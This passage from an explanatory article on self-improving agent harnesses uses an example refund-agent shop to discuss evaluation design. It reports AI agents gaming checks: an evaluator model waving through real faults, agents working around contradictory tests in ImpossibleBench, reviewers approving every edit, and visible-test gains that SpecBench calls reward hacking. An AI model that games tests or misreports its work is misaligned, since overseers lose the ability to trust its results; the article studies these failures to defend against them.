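Even as a separate evaluator, Claude was too lenient in early runs. It found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. An Anthropic engineer had to repeatedly read its logs, find verdicts that seemed wrong and revise the prompt. The engineer also sometimes preferred a middle version of a design to the last one, which is another reason to keep old versions.

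Anthropic's evaluator returns long explanations, while SEAL returns one bit. Explanations suit a generator repairing one application, because they identify what is broken and a person looks at the result. One bit is better suited to a loop that runs for months with little supervision, where detailed feedback from the check that decides which changes to keep would give the agent many chances to fit that check. Anthropic's evaluator isn't always worth its cost. With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer found that it helped only on work the generator couldn't do reliably alone. These conclusions come from a few builds that one person judged.

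A separate model can also review the edits. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses one to reject edits that copy failed cases and their answers into the agent's files. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses one to estimate the risk that an edit fits only particular cases, and withholds the record of failures from it. When the reviewer could see the failures, it accepted every edit, because it could justify any edit that addressed a real failure.

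### Passing visible tests without doing the task

Agents can also pass tests without doing what the tests were meant to measure, even when someone else wrote them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed coding tests to contradict the written task. They told agents to follow the task and stop if they found a conflict, so any pass meant that an agent had worked around the test. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time with one kind of contradiction and 76% with another.

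Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but also reduced success on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented some workarounds and kept ordinary success high. Letting agents stop and call for a person lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These models are old, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

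Visible tests can mislead even when no agent cheats. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature alone, and the hidden tests checked features in combination, as the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower. The gap tended to grow with the size of the software, and longer searches did not reliably close it. Of the three search methods used with OpenAI's Codex, always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap.

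Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it could be ordinary bugs in how features work together. The shop would have to catch both. Its agent might handle partial returns and customers with two orders, yet fail when a customer returns one item from each order.

### Running the loop

The shop needs three sets of cases for different purposes. The sizes are invented.

| Set | What the agent sees | What the shop uses it for |
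|---|---|---|
| 100 working examples, plus the agent's own tests | Contents and full results | Finding faults and developing edits |
| 300 sealed cases | Accept or reject | Deciding whether to keep an edit |
| 300 reserve cases | Nothing | Checking whether gains on the sealed cases are real |

The shop should seal the expected results, scores and tolerance along with the cases. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) adds the grading scripts and logs to that list. These should sit in read-only storage outside the agent's environment. The shop should then test that the seal works. Park and Choi placed a secret string next to their simulator and confirmed before every run that the agent could not fetch it.

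Each candidate should pass the working examples before it is tested, once, on the sealed cases, as in *Regimes*. This limits the number of verdicts the agent can learn from. Like the golden examples, the sealed cases should include both customers the agent ought to pay and customers it ought to refuse. The check can also limit cost. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a loop that rejected an edit because it doubled the agent's running cost, even though it raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944.

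After a rejection, the agent should receive only the verdict. If it needs more detail to make progress, the shop can add new failures from live conversations to the working examples.

Sealed cases still become less reliable with use, because each accept-or-reject verdict can reveal something about them, and 20 verdicts can form about a million sequences (2²⁰). If the score on the sealed cases has risen from 80% to 92% but the score on the reserve only from 80% to 83% (invented figures), most of the gain is specific to the sealed cases, and the shop should replace them. It should also replace any case that the agent or its developers have seen, and any case that a policy change has made wrong. Old cases that are still correct can become working examples.

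After replacing cases, the shop has to rescore the current version and the best earlier one on the new cases. It also has to replace the reserve if it keeps using the reserve to make decisions.

Some edits should not be accepted automatically. *Self-Harness* (2026) let models edit parts of their own scaffolds under a fixed check and improved the pass rate in all nine pairings of model and benchmark. But it concludes that higher-stakes changes need a stronger test than an unchanged pass rate. For the refund agent, these include any change to the $100 limit or the identity check, and an employee should approve them.
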